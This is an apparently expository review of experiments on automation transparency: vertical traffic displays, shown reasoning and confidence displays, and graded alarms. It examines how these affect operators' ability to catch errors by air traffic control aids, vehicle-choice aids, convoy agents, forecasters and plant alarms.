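Suppose that controllers without the display resolve 90 per cent of conflicts on routine trials and 60 per cent at the first failure, a loss of 30 percentage points. The possible readings then give quite different results:

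| What the 30 per cent measures | Success at first failure with the display | Extra successes in a group of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the loss that the display recovers | 69 per cent | about 2 |
| Rise relative to the success rate without the display | 78 per cent | about 4 |
| Percentage points added to the success rate | 90 per cent | about 7 |

Taken literally, the wording means a share of the loss, so 70 per cent would remain. Wickens describes a "large reduction" in the loss, which fits a gain of 30 percentage points better. His chart of success rates runs from 50 to 100 per cent, so any loss it shows is at most 50 points, and recovering 30 per cent of that would add at most 15. In both accounts the display helped, but in the example the largest reading of the gain is more than three times the smallest.

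The vertical display also suited this failure, because the aid made a mistake about altitude and the display showed altitude. If the aid had recommended a turn into the path of another aircraft at the same height, the danger would have been easier to see on the radar screen. If the altitude data had been wrong, the vertical display would have made an unsafe climb look safe. The benefit may therefore be specific to failures that the vertical display happens to expose. The experiments also did not test failures of a lower-degree aid, as Wickens acknowledged.

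### Better answers, but slower ones

Trapsilawati's experiments also tested situation awareness with questions about the traffic. In Wickens's pooled data, the display improved the answers whether or not the aid was reliable, but more so when it was perfectly reliable. This fits poorly with the explanation that the display helped controllers recover from the first failure by improving their awareness. If that were the reason, one might expect the gain in awareness to be at least as large with the unreliable aid. Controllers may instead have checked the display when the advice arrived.

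Trapsilawati and Chen compared the vertical display with a fuller one. They assigned 30 controllers from Singapore's civil aviation authority and air force to three groups. One group had the usual equipment and another also had the vertical display. The remaining group had a trajectory display, with four panels that showed each aircraft's vertical profile, speed, rate of climb and position from above. Every controller worked with a reliable aid, an unreliable aid and no aid, and the results below average over all three:

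| Extra display | Rated workload (0 to 100) | Correct answers to awareness questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 58.8 per cent |
| Vertical | 61.9 | 71.9 per cent |
| Trajectory | 67.4 | 57.1 per cent |

Rated workload was significantly lower with the vertical display than with no extra display. The gain in awareness was marginal (p = 0.06 for the same comparison and 0.08 for the overall test). The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, which weakens both findings. Their data also don't isolate the effects during failures, because the averages combine results for correct and incorrect advice.

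The result for the trajectory display is more surprising. That display contained the same vertical profile as the vertical display, plus three more panels, but produced no significant benefit over the ordinary equipment. Trapsilawati and Chen attribute this to information overload, although they also say that controllers needed more training with the new displays. The fuller display did not help more than the simpler one, which filled a specific gap in what controllers could see.

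*Situation awareness and workload with the use of conflict resolution aid* (Yeo, 2016), a student project at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, compared 12 participants who had the vertical display with 12 who did not. With a reliable aid, participants with the display answered more awareness questions correctly and let fewer run out of time. But they took longer to answer, whether they had a reliable aid, an unreliable aid or no aid.

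The delay may simply be the time participants took to look something up on another screen, in which case their answers were better because they checked. It could also mean that they knew the situation less well without looking. Which explanation is right would matter during a failure, because the aid in Trapsilawati and Chen's simulation gave its advice only two minutes before a conflict, and a controller handling several other aircraft might not have time to consult the display.

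### When the display and the advice share an error

Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested a harder case than the vertical display. In their case, the display and the advice depended on the same faulty data.

The experiment used an ecological interface, which displays the constraints of the work and lets the operator find a solution within them. When a participant selected an aircraft, a circular diagram showed the headings and speeds it could fly. Triangles covered the combinations that would lead to a conflict with another aircraft, so any combination outside the triangles looked safe. All the aircraft flew at the same altitude, which kept the problem to two dimensions.

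The main screen plotted aircraft positions from radar, while the diagram used positions that the aircraft broadcast. Field studies have found errors of up to 7.5 nautical miles in such broadcasts. In the faulty scenarios, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position. This shifted its triangle on the diagram, which could leave a gap that looked safe but was not. Participants could detect the error only by noticing that the triangle did not line up with the aircraft on the main screen.

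All 16 participants had the diagram. For eight of them, clicking on a triangle highlighted the aircraft that caused it, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle. The experiment therefore tested whether linking the diagram to the aircraft helps, and did not compare an ecological interface with an ordinary one.

The automation gave participants advice and carried it out after 30 seconds unless they rejected it. In each faulty scenario, three of the four pieces of advice were wrong. The participants were students and staff who knew the diagram from earlier work, none of them professional controllers. They had seen two position errors in training and knew that more could occur. The researchers mixed in scenarios without advice to make errors seem rare. However, a participant who has practised finding a fault is better prepared than a controller who meets one for the first time after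 months of correct advice.

The researchers asked participants to think aloud and recorded whether they could name the faulty aircraft and describe its error. In the more complex traffic, significantly more people did so with the explicit links (p = 0.046). With eight people in each group, the reported test statistic corresponds to a difference of about four people, such as seven successes against three. An exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives p ≈ 0.12 for that split. In the simpler traffic, the difference was not significant.

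Better diagnosis did not lead participants to reject significantly more bad advice. Both groups accepted much of the wrong advice, and only three of the 16 participants rejected nearly all of it. This was partly because participants could steer an aircraft only after the automation had given advice about it, and many accepted the advice as a quick way to take control and then fly the aircraft as they preferred. Acceptance was therefore a poor measure of whether people had noticed the error. Some participants also mistakenly thought the advice was safe but inefficient, and accepted it, planning to improve it later.

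The explicit links also had drawbacks. In the simpler faulty scenario, people who had them took longer to respond to advice and opened more diagrams, although their rated workload did not differ significantly. This was contrary to the researchers' expectation that the links would make checking more efficient. The links seem to have shown participants more alternatives to the advice, which encouraged them to work around the automation. A display that shows every workable solution therefore gives operators more reasons to disagree with advice, even when the advice is good.

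*Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* (2019), another air traffic control experiment, reports no significant differences between transparency levels in acceptance of advice, workload or frustration. The group with more explicit transparency received more short-term collision alerts. Both groups could preview the automation's solution and compare it with their own, but neither made full use of this. The experiment measured responses to advice in general, so it does not show how people would have coped with a first failure. However, the underused preview supports the concern that operators may not consult a display during routine work.

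### Hidden automation in a nuclear control room

Skraaning and Jamieson tested transparency under more realistic conditions, with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. In their first two experiments, displays showed how controllers, protection systems, interlocks and other automation that acts on individual components worked. For example, an interlock might prevent a pump from starting until a valve is open. A crew that cannot see the interlock may conclude that the pump is broken instead of opening the valve.

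The benefit of these displays did not recur in the third experiment, where automation took over the plant to carry out procedures and dedicated displays represented the automation as an agent.

An interlock that holds back a pump is working correctly, but the crew has difficulty because they cannot see what it is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson call this kind of problem "hidden automation influence" and recommend transparency to compensate for it. They expect transparency to lead to more effective reliance, more appropriate trust, better understanding and greater satisfaction.

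A plant fault, such as a leaking pipe, is also different from an automation failure. A transparent display could help a crew deal with a leak by showing what the automation has already done about it, but this would not show how well the crew would respond if the automation closed the wrong valve. The results are therefore evidence about the failure-recovery penalty only if the automation itself malfunctioned or misled the crews during the scenarios. Wickens and colleagues made the same objection to the pair's study of degrees of automation.

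The third experiment is also hard to interpret as a test of agent transparency in general. It changed both the automation and the displays, which were now dedicated to the agent. Crews may have gained nothing because procedure automation is harder to explain, or because they paid little attention to the new displays. Failing to replicate a benefit is also weaker evidence than finding harm, particularly in simulators where every observation requires a whole licensed crew.

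### One surprise per person

A first failure can surprise each controller only once, so researchers get a single result per person, which is whether the controller kept the aircraft apart. They also cannot test the same controller's first failure both with and without the display. They have to compare different people, and differences in skill add to the uncertainty.

The earlier example shows how much this matters. If 60 per cent of controllers succeed without the display, an experiment with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit needs:

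- about 30 people in each group if the display raises success to 90 per cent;
- about 100 in each group if it raises success to 78 per cent;
- about 440 in each group if it raises success to 69 per cent.

Wickens had to pool two experiments to reach 24 participants in each group. That sample is nearly large enough if the 30 per cent offset means 30 percentage points, but far too small if it means 30 per cent of the loss.

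Small groups can also make a real benefit look larger than it is. With 24 people in each group, a difference in success rates has to reach roughly 25 percentage points to be statistically significant. If a display truly adds 10 points, the measured difference will be that large only in an unusually favourable sample, and the published result will then be at least twice the true benefit.

Researchers can get more information from each surprise failure by using a finer measure than success or failure, such as how close the aircraft came to each other. Response times are less useful, because people who never notice the failure have none. Researchers can also run larger experiments with students, who are easier to recruit than controllers but may approach the task differently. Repeating the failure, as Griffiths and colleagues did, measures more precisely how people cope with automation they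 already know can fail.

Another problem is that these experiments usually give every participant the same planted failure. Wickens's study of 48 controllers shows how a vertical display affects responses to advice that creates a secondary conflict, but the result might not carry over to a different error, even with thousands of participants. Researchers could give different participants different failures, but they would then need enough people to separate the effect of the display from the difficulty of each failure.

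More recent work on transparency has also used imperfect aids without isolating a first failure. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, used a simplified simulation of avoiding collisions at sea. In one experiment, participants who learned beforehand which features of the task the aid used to make its recommendations followed its advice more often and performed better. This gives some support to Wickens's view that training can serve as transparency. Following advice more often helps when the advice is right, but an operator who meets a first failure has to reject it.

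## Showing the reasoning behind advice that is often wrong

Most experiments on transparency expose each participant to several errors rather than a single surprise failure. The automated aid typically gives wrong advice on 10 to 35 per cent of trials, so researchers can measure how well people tell wrong advice from right. A fuller display can improve decisions by leading people to accept more right advice or reject more wrong advice, but only rejecting wrong advice bears directly on the failure-recovery penalty.

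### Choosing between uncrewed vehicles

Much of this research asks participants to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. In the version by Gegoff and colleagues, from the University of Western Australia, participants have 60 seconds to pick the better vehicle for reaching a search area. Percentage weights, such as 45, 45 and 10, show how much travel time, fuel use and discoverability matter for the mission. A map shows each vehicle's figures and marks factors such as traffic or thunderstorms, which change a vehicle's figures only if they are on its path.

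An aid makes the same comparison and recommends one of the vehicles. It errs by overlooking a factor or miscalculating its effect. Suppose one vehicle needs 20 minutes and the other 25, but traffic adds 10 minutes to the first vehicle's time. An aid that overlooks the traffic will score the first vehicle as faster. It may recommend the wrong vehicle if travel time has a high weight, but if the weight is only 10 per cent, the recommendation will often still be right.

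The map already shows everything participants need to check the advice, so the task tests whether a display makes checking easier, not whether it reveals information they could not otherwise find.

Mercado and colleagues used an earlier task of this kind. Their agent was wrong on three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information such as the commander's intent. Students made better decisions when the display showed the agent's reasoning, and better still when it also showed projections. Later results are less consistent. Gegoff and colleagues note that transparency usually makes people more accurate but can also make them readier to agree with the aid. In some experiments, a fuller display did not help people catch more errors, and in others they caught fewer.

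### Measuring sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell signals from noise, gives a formula for sensitivity (d′) and another for bias (c):

- d′ = z(hits) − z(false acceptances)
- c = −[z(hits) + z(false acceptances)] / 2

In the formulas, hits are a share of all right advice and false acceptances (misuse) are a share of all wrong advice, so people who correctly reject 60 per cent of wrong advice falsely accept the other 40 per cent. The function z takes a share and gives the point below which that share of a normal curve lies, where the curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. So z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(40%) is about −0.25.

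Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0, and d′ rises as the two rates move apart. The value of c is negative when the person leans towards accepting advice and positive when they lean towards rejecting it.

An invented example shows how these measures can rise without any improvement in catching errors. Suppose that an aid gives right advice on 150 of 200 missions and wrong advice on the other 50. With a plain display, people accept 80 per cent of the right advice and reject 60 per cent of the wrong advice. A fuller display raises hits to 90 per cent and leaves correct rejections at 60 per cent. The last row shows a display that makes people equally ready to accept right advice but does not improve their sensitivity:

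| Display | Right advice accepted (of 150) | Wrong advice rejected (of 50) | Correct decisions (of 200) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 120 | 30 | 150 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Fuller | 135 | 30 | 165 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Only increases acceptance | 135 | about 21 | about 156 | 1.09 | −0.73 |

With the fuller display, people make 15 more correct decisions and their d′ rises by 0.44, but they catch no more of the wrong advice. With the display in the last row, they miss 29 pieces of wrong advice instead of 20, yet they still make more correct decisions because right advice is three times as common as wrong advice. Overall accuracy or d′ alone therefore cannot show whether a display helps people when the automation fails. Readers also need the rate of correct rejections.

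### More detail at 65 and 90 per cent reliability

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports a result much like the second row of the table. The researchers gave 193 participants, mostly young adults with no experience of the task, 120 missions each. The aid was 65 per cent reliable for about half of them and 90 per cent reliable for the rest. In each group, some saw only the aid's final score for each vehicle, while others also saw how the aid had calculated it.

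| Measure | Final scores only | Scores and their calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 88 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the fuller display had no significant effect on correct rejections. With the more reliable aid, participants who saw only the final scores rejected 67 per cent of the wrong plans, and those who also saw the calculation rejected 65 per cent.

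Showing the calculation helped mainly with the less reliable aid. Participants who saw only final scores had fewer hits with the 65 per cent aid than with the 90 per cent aid, but those who saw the calculation did about equally well with both. The researchers concluded that transparency prevents the disuse that an unreliable aid encourages.

That conclusion depends on a strict definition of a hit, which required participants to choose the right plan and correctly judge whether the information behind it was accurate. Someone who accepted a right plan but overlooked a harmless miscalculation did not score a hit. The fuller display made such miscalculations easier to see, so part of the gain may come from participants judging the information better rather than rejecting right advice less often.

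Among participants who saw the calculation, those whose aid was 65 per cent reliable rejected 76 per cent of the wrong plans, while those whose aid was 90 per cent reliable rejected 65 per cent. The researchers suggest that people with the more reliable aid examined the detailed display less closely, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers did not record where people looked, and the interaction between reliability and transparency was not significant (p = 0.12). The reported p-value of 0.02 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.04.

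Still, their article describes an earlier experiment with a simulated swarm of vehicles that points the same way. People misused an aid that was 90 per cent reliable more than one that was 70 per cent reliable. Transparency made people more accurate overall but did not change the effect of reliability.

### Charts with and without a recommendation

A recommendation may discourage people from examining the information behind it. Gegoff and colleagues tested this by giving 142 students 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw no charts of the aid's scores, another saw charts of the final scores, and a third saw charts that also showed the calculation. The recommendation was wrong on 17.5 per cent of missions.

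Students chose the right vehicle on 89 per cent of missions with recommendations and 85 per cent without. During practice, without any help, they were right 86 per cent of the time. Accepting every recommendation would have made them right 82.5 per cent of the time. The aid improved their decisions even though it was slightly less accurate than they were. This can happen because people and the aid make mistakes on different missions, and a disagreement gives the person a reason to reconsider.

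The charts significantly improved choices only when they came with a recommendation. However, the interaction between charts and recommendations was not significant (p = 0.28), so the data do not show that charts help more with a recommendation than without one.

After each mission, students with charts also had to say whether the aid's information had been accurate. They were right on 94 per cent of missions without a recommendation and 93 per cent with one. The difference was statistically significant, and Gegoff and colleagues take it as a sign that people scrutinized the charts more when they had no recommendation. But a gap of one percentage point gives little reason to worry that recommendations stop people from checking, at least when they have to judge the information after every mission.

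In the missions with recommendations, the charts raised sensitivity, with d′ values between 1.97 and 2.53, and made students more inclined to agree with the aid. The second row of the invented example shows the same combination, which can occur whether or not people get better at catching errors.

The 193-person study found a speed gain but had no group without a display of scores, which this experiment included. Students without charts took 14.2 seconds to make a correct decision, those with the full calculation took 15.7 seconds and those with only the final scores took 19.9 seconds. Workload followed the same order, at 51.3, 52.9 and 59.3. A well-designed detailed display therefore slowed people less and added less workload than a sparser one, but it did not make them faster than having no charts.

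### Higher stakes and fewer checks

People may check advice more carefully when a mistake would be expensive. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2021), Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues used financial incentives to make some uncrewed-vehicle decisions riskier than others. Participants could check the aid's advice with a calculator but incurred a penalty for doing so.

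On high-risk decisions, participants rejected more wrong advice, used the calculator more and reported higher workload. A more transparent display did not make their decisions more accurate or change their workload. It led them to use the calculator less and removed the extra time they otherwise spent on high-risk decisions.

Loft and colleagues count both effects of the display as benefits. This is reasonable if the display gave people the same information as the calculator, since they then made equally good decisions with less effort. But people who stop using an independent check are more exposed to errors the display does not show, such as the faulty aircraft positions in the Delft experiment. We can learn little about that risk from unchanged accuracy on visible errors.

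### Convoy routes and complacency

Complacency is the tendency to check automation too little because one assumes it is right. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether showing people an agent's reasoning reduces complacency. In the first of two experiments, 60 people supervised a convoy of three vehicles with help from RoboLeader, an agent that recommends route changes. They also had to spot threats on camera views and answer a commander's questions.

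Each of the 60 participants completed three missions of about 30 minutes. In each mission, RoboLeader recommended six detours around possible hazards, such as fog or congested traffic. Two of the six were wrong, and participants could tell which from the commander's messages about whether a hazard was real or had cleared. Participants were split into three equal groups. The first received only the recommendations, the second also received the reasons, and the third received both the reasons and the age of the information behind them.

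| What RoboLeader provided | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Right advice rejected (of 12) | Trust rating (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |

When people were also shown a reason for each recommendation, they accepted almost two-thirds fewer wrong recommendations on average, with no significant change in how much right advice they rejected. Applying the formulas to the group averages gives a d′ of roughly 1.4 with the recommendation alone and 2.2 with the reason, so people became better at telling right advice from wrong. They also became less inclined to accept everything, as c moved from about −0.8 to −0.2.

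Nearly all the improvement came from catching errors, the reverse of the invented example. The overall score understates this gain. People made 14.1 of 18 decisions correctly with the recommendation alone and 15.7 with the reason, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

A plausible explanation is that participants could tell from the reason what to check. A bare recommendation to change route does not show which of the commander's messages is relevant. If RoboLeader gives fog as the reason, a participant who remembers that the fog has cleared can reject the detour.

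Adding the age of the information removed much of the benefit. The number of wrong recommendations accepted rose from 1.14 to 2.65, and d′ fell to about 1.7. Wright and colleagues had predicted this because they expected too much information to overload people, but their data do not support that explanation. Rated workload and eye movements did not differ significantly between the groups, and people who saw the age of the information reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason.

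The researchers' other explanation, that the added information was ambiguous, fits better. A report that is four hours old may still be true, so people cannot tell from its age alone whether to accept the detour. Those who remain unsure may follow the recommendation by default.

Participants also gave the lowest trust ratings to the version with which they caught the most errors, and these ratings were significantly lower than those for the version that showed the age of the information. Trust ratings therefore cannot replace a measure of how well people use an aid, because people who have just caught an agent making mistakes have good reason to trust it less.

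The task is a limited test of how people respond to dangerous failures, because the researchers told participants that the proposed detour would be at least as safe as the original route. Someone who accepted a wrong recommendation therefore made an unnecessary detour but did not lead the convoy into danger, and a cautious person might have accepted it for that reason.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both the current route and the proposed one, and reasons for the advice had little effect on complacency. Adding the age of the information again seemed to encourage complacency, since people performed worse and decided faster. Results also depended more on differences between individuals. The two experiments suggest that a reason helps most when operators lack another good way to judge the advice. This may also be why the vertical display in air traffic control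 worked.

### Raw data that matches or exposes an error

RoboLeader's reasons were useful because they helped people find conflicts between the advice and other information. In the master's thesis *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Colorado State University), Short (2026) tested the effects of extra information with and without such a conflict.

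Students played advisers to a school that should close if at least 6 inches of snow fell. In each trial, an automated forecaster predicted the snowfall, the student decided whether to close the school, and the student then learned how much snow had fallen. The forecaster was 70 per cent reliable for some students and 90 per cent reliable for others. Each student completed ten trials with the forecast alone and ten with both the forecast and raw data. The raw data were coloured icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure, plus a map showing whether the wind would carry the storm towards the school.

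The first experiment had 208 participants, of whom Short analysed 202. The icons always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, as might happen when the weather turns out differently from what the data suggested. The second experiment had 163 participants, of whom Short analysed 161. Its icons agreed with the snow that later fell, so a student who read them correctly could see when the forecaster had misinterpreted its data.

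| Effect of adding raw data | Icons matched the forecast | Icons matched the actual snowfall |
|---|---|---|
| How often students followed the forecast | No significant change | Lower |
| Correct decisions | Lower | No significant change |
| Trust in each forecast | Higher | Higher |

The first result is partly unsurprising, because icons that repeat the forecaster's mistake cannot help anyone find it. Students could therefore do no better than follow every forecast. Rejecting one because of the icons was a guess, and guessing against a forecaster that is usually right tends to lower accuracy.

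The second result is more of a problem for the idea that exposing the raw data is enough. The data made students warier of the forecasts without clearly improving their judgement. They followed the forecasts less often but did not become more accurate, so the extra rejections must have included about as much right advice as wrong advice.

The design of the icons probably contributed. Short set the number of warning signs according to the amount of snow, but students did not know the rule. Two warning signs stood for 4 to 6 inches, a range that spans the threshold for closing the school. All the forecaster's consequential errors were 2-inch errors that crossed this threshold, so even an attentive student might not have been able to detect some of them from the icons. Several participants said the icons confused them.

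The comparison of forecasts with and without icons is also flawed, because the same fictitious forecasters, each with a fixed set of ten forecasts, always came with the icons. Their sets contained four forecasts of 5 or 6 inches, compared with three in the sets without icons. Students followed forecasts least often near the threshold, so some of the drop in accuracy in the first experiment may come from harder trials. Comparing the two experiments avoids this problem because they used the same forecasts. Decisions were more accurate when the icons exposed errors, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

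Short describes students as depending too much on the 70 per cent forecaster, because they followed it more than 80 per cent of the time. But accepting advice only as often as it is right is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell which advice is wrong. Following a random 70 per cent of the forecasts would lead to the right decision 58 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for following all of them. Accepting less advice helps only if people choose the right forecasts to reject.

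Most students preferred forecasts with icons, 78 per cent in the first experiment and 84 per cent in the second, regardless of the icons' effect. More than half in each experiment thought those forecasts were more accurate, although forecasts with and without icons were equally reliable. A designer who relied on user preferences would have added the icons in the first experiment, where accuracy fell.

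### From frequent errors to rare ones

Frequent errors are useful in experiments because each participant supplies many observations. In Wright and colleagues' experiment, 20 people per group were enough to show a large difference because each person received six wrong recommendations.

The disadvantage is that people expect the errors. The Western Australian researchers warned participants that the aid was imperfect and gave feedback after every mission. The aid was 90 per cent reliable, so each participant encountered an error in its information on 12 of 120 missions. By contrast, the air traffic controllers in Trapsilawati's experiments worked through several blocks of perfect advice before the aid failed.

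The uncrewed-vehicle task also keeps people looking at the display. Participants had to choose a vehicle on every mission, and in both Western Australian experiments with charts they had to judge whether the aid's information was accurate. An operator who has stopped checking does neither. The convoy task is closer to real supervision because people had other work to do, but RoboLeader still stopped and waited for an answer each time it made a recommendation. None of these tasks included a failure in which the automation gave no advice.

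Such experiments therefore mainly test whether a display lets attentive people recognize an error. A negative result is informative about rare failures, because if people who expect errors cannot find them with a display, people who expect none are unlikely to do better. Participants in the 193-person experiment had room to improve, since they accepted roughly a third of the wrong plans from the more reliable aid even though they knew it made mistakes.

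A positive result is harder to extend to aids that are rarely wrong. It shows that the necessary information is on the screen and that people can use it, but not that they will still look at it after months of correct advice. Results at different levels of reliability suggest that people check less as an aid improves, though the evidence is mixed and none of it covers aids that are more than 90 per cent reliable. Data from only two levels cannot show whether checking declines gradually or nearly stops as reliability rises from 90 to 99.9 per cent.

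The usual measures also become less useful as errors become rare. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a display that raises hits from 90 to 95 per cent adds about 50 correct decisions, while one that raises the chance of catching the error from 20 to 80 per cent adds 0.6 on average. The first display does much better on overall accuracy, but an operator of a chemical plant would probably want the second.

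When nearly all advice is right, people who often reject it will make more mistakes than people who accept nearly all of it, so a tendency to accept advice is not a fault in itself. But the same tendency makes the rare error hard to catch. A display can resolve this conflict only if it makes wrong advice look different from right advice at a glance.

Researchers could learn more from experiments like these by separately analysing how each participant responded to their first wrong recommendation. The 193-person experiment had about 96 people for each display. If 65 per cent of those with the simpler display caught their first error, a sample of that size would have a good chance of detecting a rise to about 83 per cent with the fuller one. Participants would still have known to expect errors, but they would not yet have had practice at finding them.

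## Showing the automation's confidence and the conditions in which it errs

Displaying the automation's confidence in each piece of advice is meant to show operators which advice is most likely to be wrong, so that they can catch rare errors without checking everything. A confidence figure takes less time to read than a chart of the aid's reasoning, so showing it might add back less of the work that automation saves. But the figure is useful only to operators who have some way of checking the advice.

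### Four displays

Designers can inform operators about the chance of error in at least four ways. The examples in this table concern an invented aid that recommends routes for delivery drones:

| Display | Example | How it can direct checking |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | The aid is right in 90 per cent of cases | Shows how much to check in general, but not which cases |
| Case-by-case confidence | The aid is 60 per cent confident in this route | Picks out single cases |
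| Graded alarm, or likelihood alarm | Amber for a possible collision, red for a probable one | Shows which alarms to deal with first |
| Conditions in which the aid errs | The aid is less accurate in fog | Picks out a class of cases, which the operator has to recognize |

A graded alarm shows confidence case by case, but in only a few levels. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) also distinguishes confidence from uncertainty about the surroundings, which some of the uncrewed-vehicle displays included. A note that fog may slow a vehicle tells the operator that one input is uncertain, but the operator still has to work out whether that input matters for the advice. A confidence figure applies to the whole recommendation.

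Theories of attention hold that people look where they expect to learn something useful. This suggests that operators will check the evidence behind a piece of advice when the automation shows low confidence and skip it when confidence is high. A confidence display can save effort only if operators skip some checks, so they risk missing errors in high-confidence advice.

### When confidence improves decisions

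Much depends on what the operator does with the confidence figure, as an invented example shows. Suppose an aid advises on 100 cases with two options each. It marks 50 as high confidence and is right in 90 per cent of them, and it marks the other 50 as low confidence and is right in 60 per cent. It is therefore right in 45 + 30 = 75 cases.

| What the operator does | Right decisions (of 100) | Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | Right advice rejected (of 75) |
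|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all advice | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts high-confidence advice and rejects the rest | 65 | 20 | 30 |
| Accepts high-confidence advice and decides the other cases alone, with 70 per cent accuracy | 80 | 14 | 9 |

Rejecting all low-confidence advice catches the most errors but produces the fewest right decisions, because that advice is still right more often than wrong. Rejecting it all helps only when it is right less than half the time. Operators do better here by deciding the low-confidence cases without the aid, since they are right in 70 per cent of them and the aid is right in 60 per cent.

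In this example, the marks improve decisions only if the operator's own accuracy is between 60 and 90 per cent. Below that range it is better to accept everything, and above it to decide everything alone. The gain is largest at 75 per cent, where using the marks produces 82.5 right decisions out of 100 and either simpler strategy produces 75. An operator with 95 per cent accuracy would make 2.5 fewer right decisions by relying on the marks but would have only half as many cases to work through, which may be worthwhile in a busy control room.

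The example assumes that operators are as accurate in low-confidence cases as in others, which may be false. An aid may have low confidence because fog has blurred the camera image, and the operator may have only that image to judge from. If the operator's accuracy drops below 60 per cent in those cases, the marks cannot improve decisions.

Operators also need a fair idea of their own accuracy. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, participants rated their confidence in their own decisions about as highly as their trust in a much better aid (d′ of 1.79 for the participants and 2.6 for the aid). As a result, they relied on the aid too little. Operators who misjudge themselves in this way would take over too many cases.

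### Pilots and an icing aid

The best-known evidence for confidence displays comes from simulated flights in which ice formed on the aircraft. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an earlier experiment that showed why pilots might need help judging an icing aid. In it, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches each. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's icing status, and nine had a display that told them what to do. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was inaccurate, the failure-recovery penalty appeared again. Pilots with either display did worse than those without an aid, and the drop was larger with the display that gave commands, which did more of the deciding.

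McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, then tested whether confidence information would reduce such errors. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moved like an aircraft, with an icing aid based on a neural network. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated graph of its confidence.

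Pilots with the graph had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. That last result is unusually relevant to recovery, since many experiments record only whether people accept advice.

However, the confidence information in this experiment was easy to exploit. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the aid was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and only 25 per cent when its confidence was low. Many pilots reported that they always disagreed with low-confidence advice. If 100 two-option cases had been split evenly between high and low confidence, accepting the high-confidence advice and rejecting the rest would have led to 82 right decisions, compared with 57 for accepting everything. In the invented example above, the same rule did worse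 than accepting everything.

The rule still made pilots reject low-confidence advice that was right. A designer who knew that an aid was wrong three times out of four at low confidence could withhold that advice, or reverse it if there were only two options. The experiment is good evidence that pilots will use confidence information under time pressure, but weaker evidence that showing confidence helps when an aid's low-confidence advice is usually right.

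### Alarms with more than two stages

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. Designers tend to make it go off at slight signs of trouble so that it misses nothing, and as a result most of its alarms may be false. Operators who have had many false alarms respond slowly to new ones or ignore them (the "cry wolf" effect). A graded alarm sorts alerts by how likely a problem is, with a yellow warning for a possible problem and a red alarm for a probable one.

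*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) compared alarms with two, three and four stages. Forty-four students played operators of a chemical plant. An automatic system checked about six containers of product a minute and showed a green light or an alert for each. After an alert, the student had five seconds to decide, from the alert alone, whether to repair the container. Meanwhile, the student had to order chemicals by subtracting one three-digit number from another. Students lost the same number of points for a needless repair as for a missed fault.

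The three systems were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones. Each gave 68 alerts for every 100 containers, of which 30 were faulty:

| System | Alert | Number of alerts | Share that were correct | Alerts that students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | Red | 68 | 43 per cent | 38 |
| Three stages | Red | 16 | 88 per cent | 16 |
| Three stages | Yellow | 52 | 29 per cent | 12 |
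| Four stages | Red | 16 | 88 per cent | 16 |
| Four stages | Amber | 18 | 50 per cent | 12 |
| Four stages | Yellow | 34 | 18 per cent | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults did not differ significantly, and neither did performance on the ordering task.

With three stages, misses were hard to reduce because students ignored most yellow warnings, and these covered roughly half of all the faults (29 per cent of 52 warnings, or about 15 faulty containers). Students were right to ignore them under the scoring rules, since 71 per cent were false and a repair was penalised as much as a fault. In a real plant, a missed fault may cost far more than a needless check. Operators would then have to respond to yellow warnings as well, and grading would mainly help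 them decide what to check first.

Wiczorek and colleagues also suggest that the extra stages themselves may have had little effect. Students using the four-stage alarm treated its yellow warnings almost like green lights, so they may in effect have used a two-stage alarm with a stricter threshold. An ordinary alarm with that threshold might have worked just as well.

Results were more encouraging in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014), which gave some participants the chance to check alerts against raw data. Checking improved decisions about the alerts with both two-stage and graded alarms, and it made people worse at their second task only with the two-stage alarm. Overall performance was best when people had graded alarms and the chance to check. A remedy for the failure-recovery penalty should likewise let people check more without giving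 up the attention that the alarm saves them.

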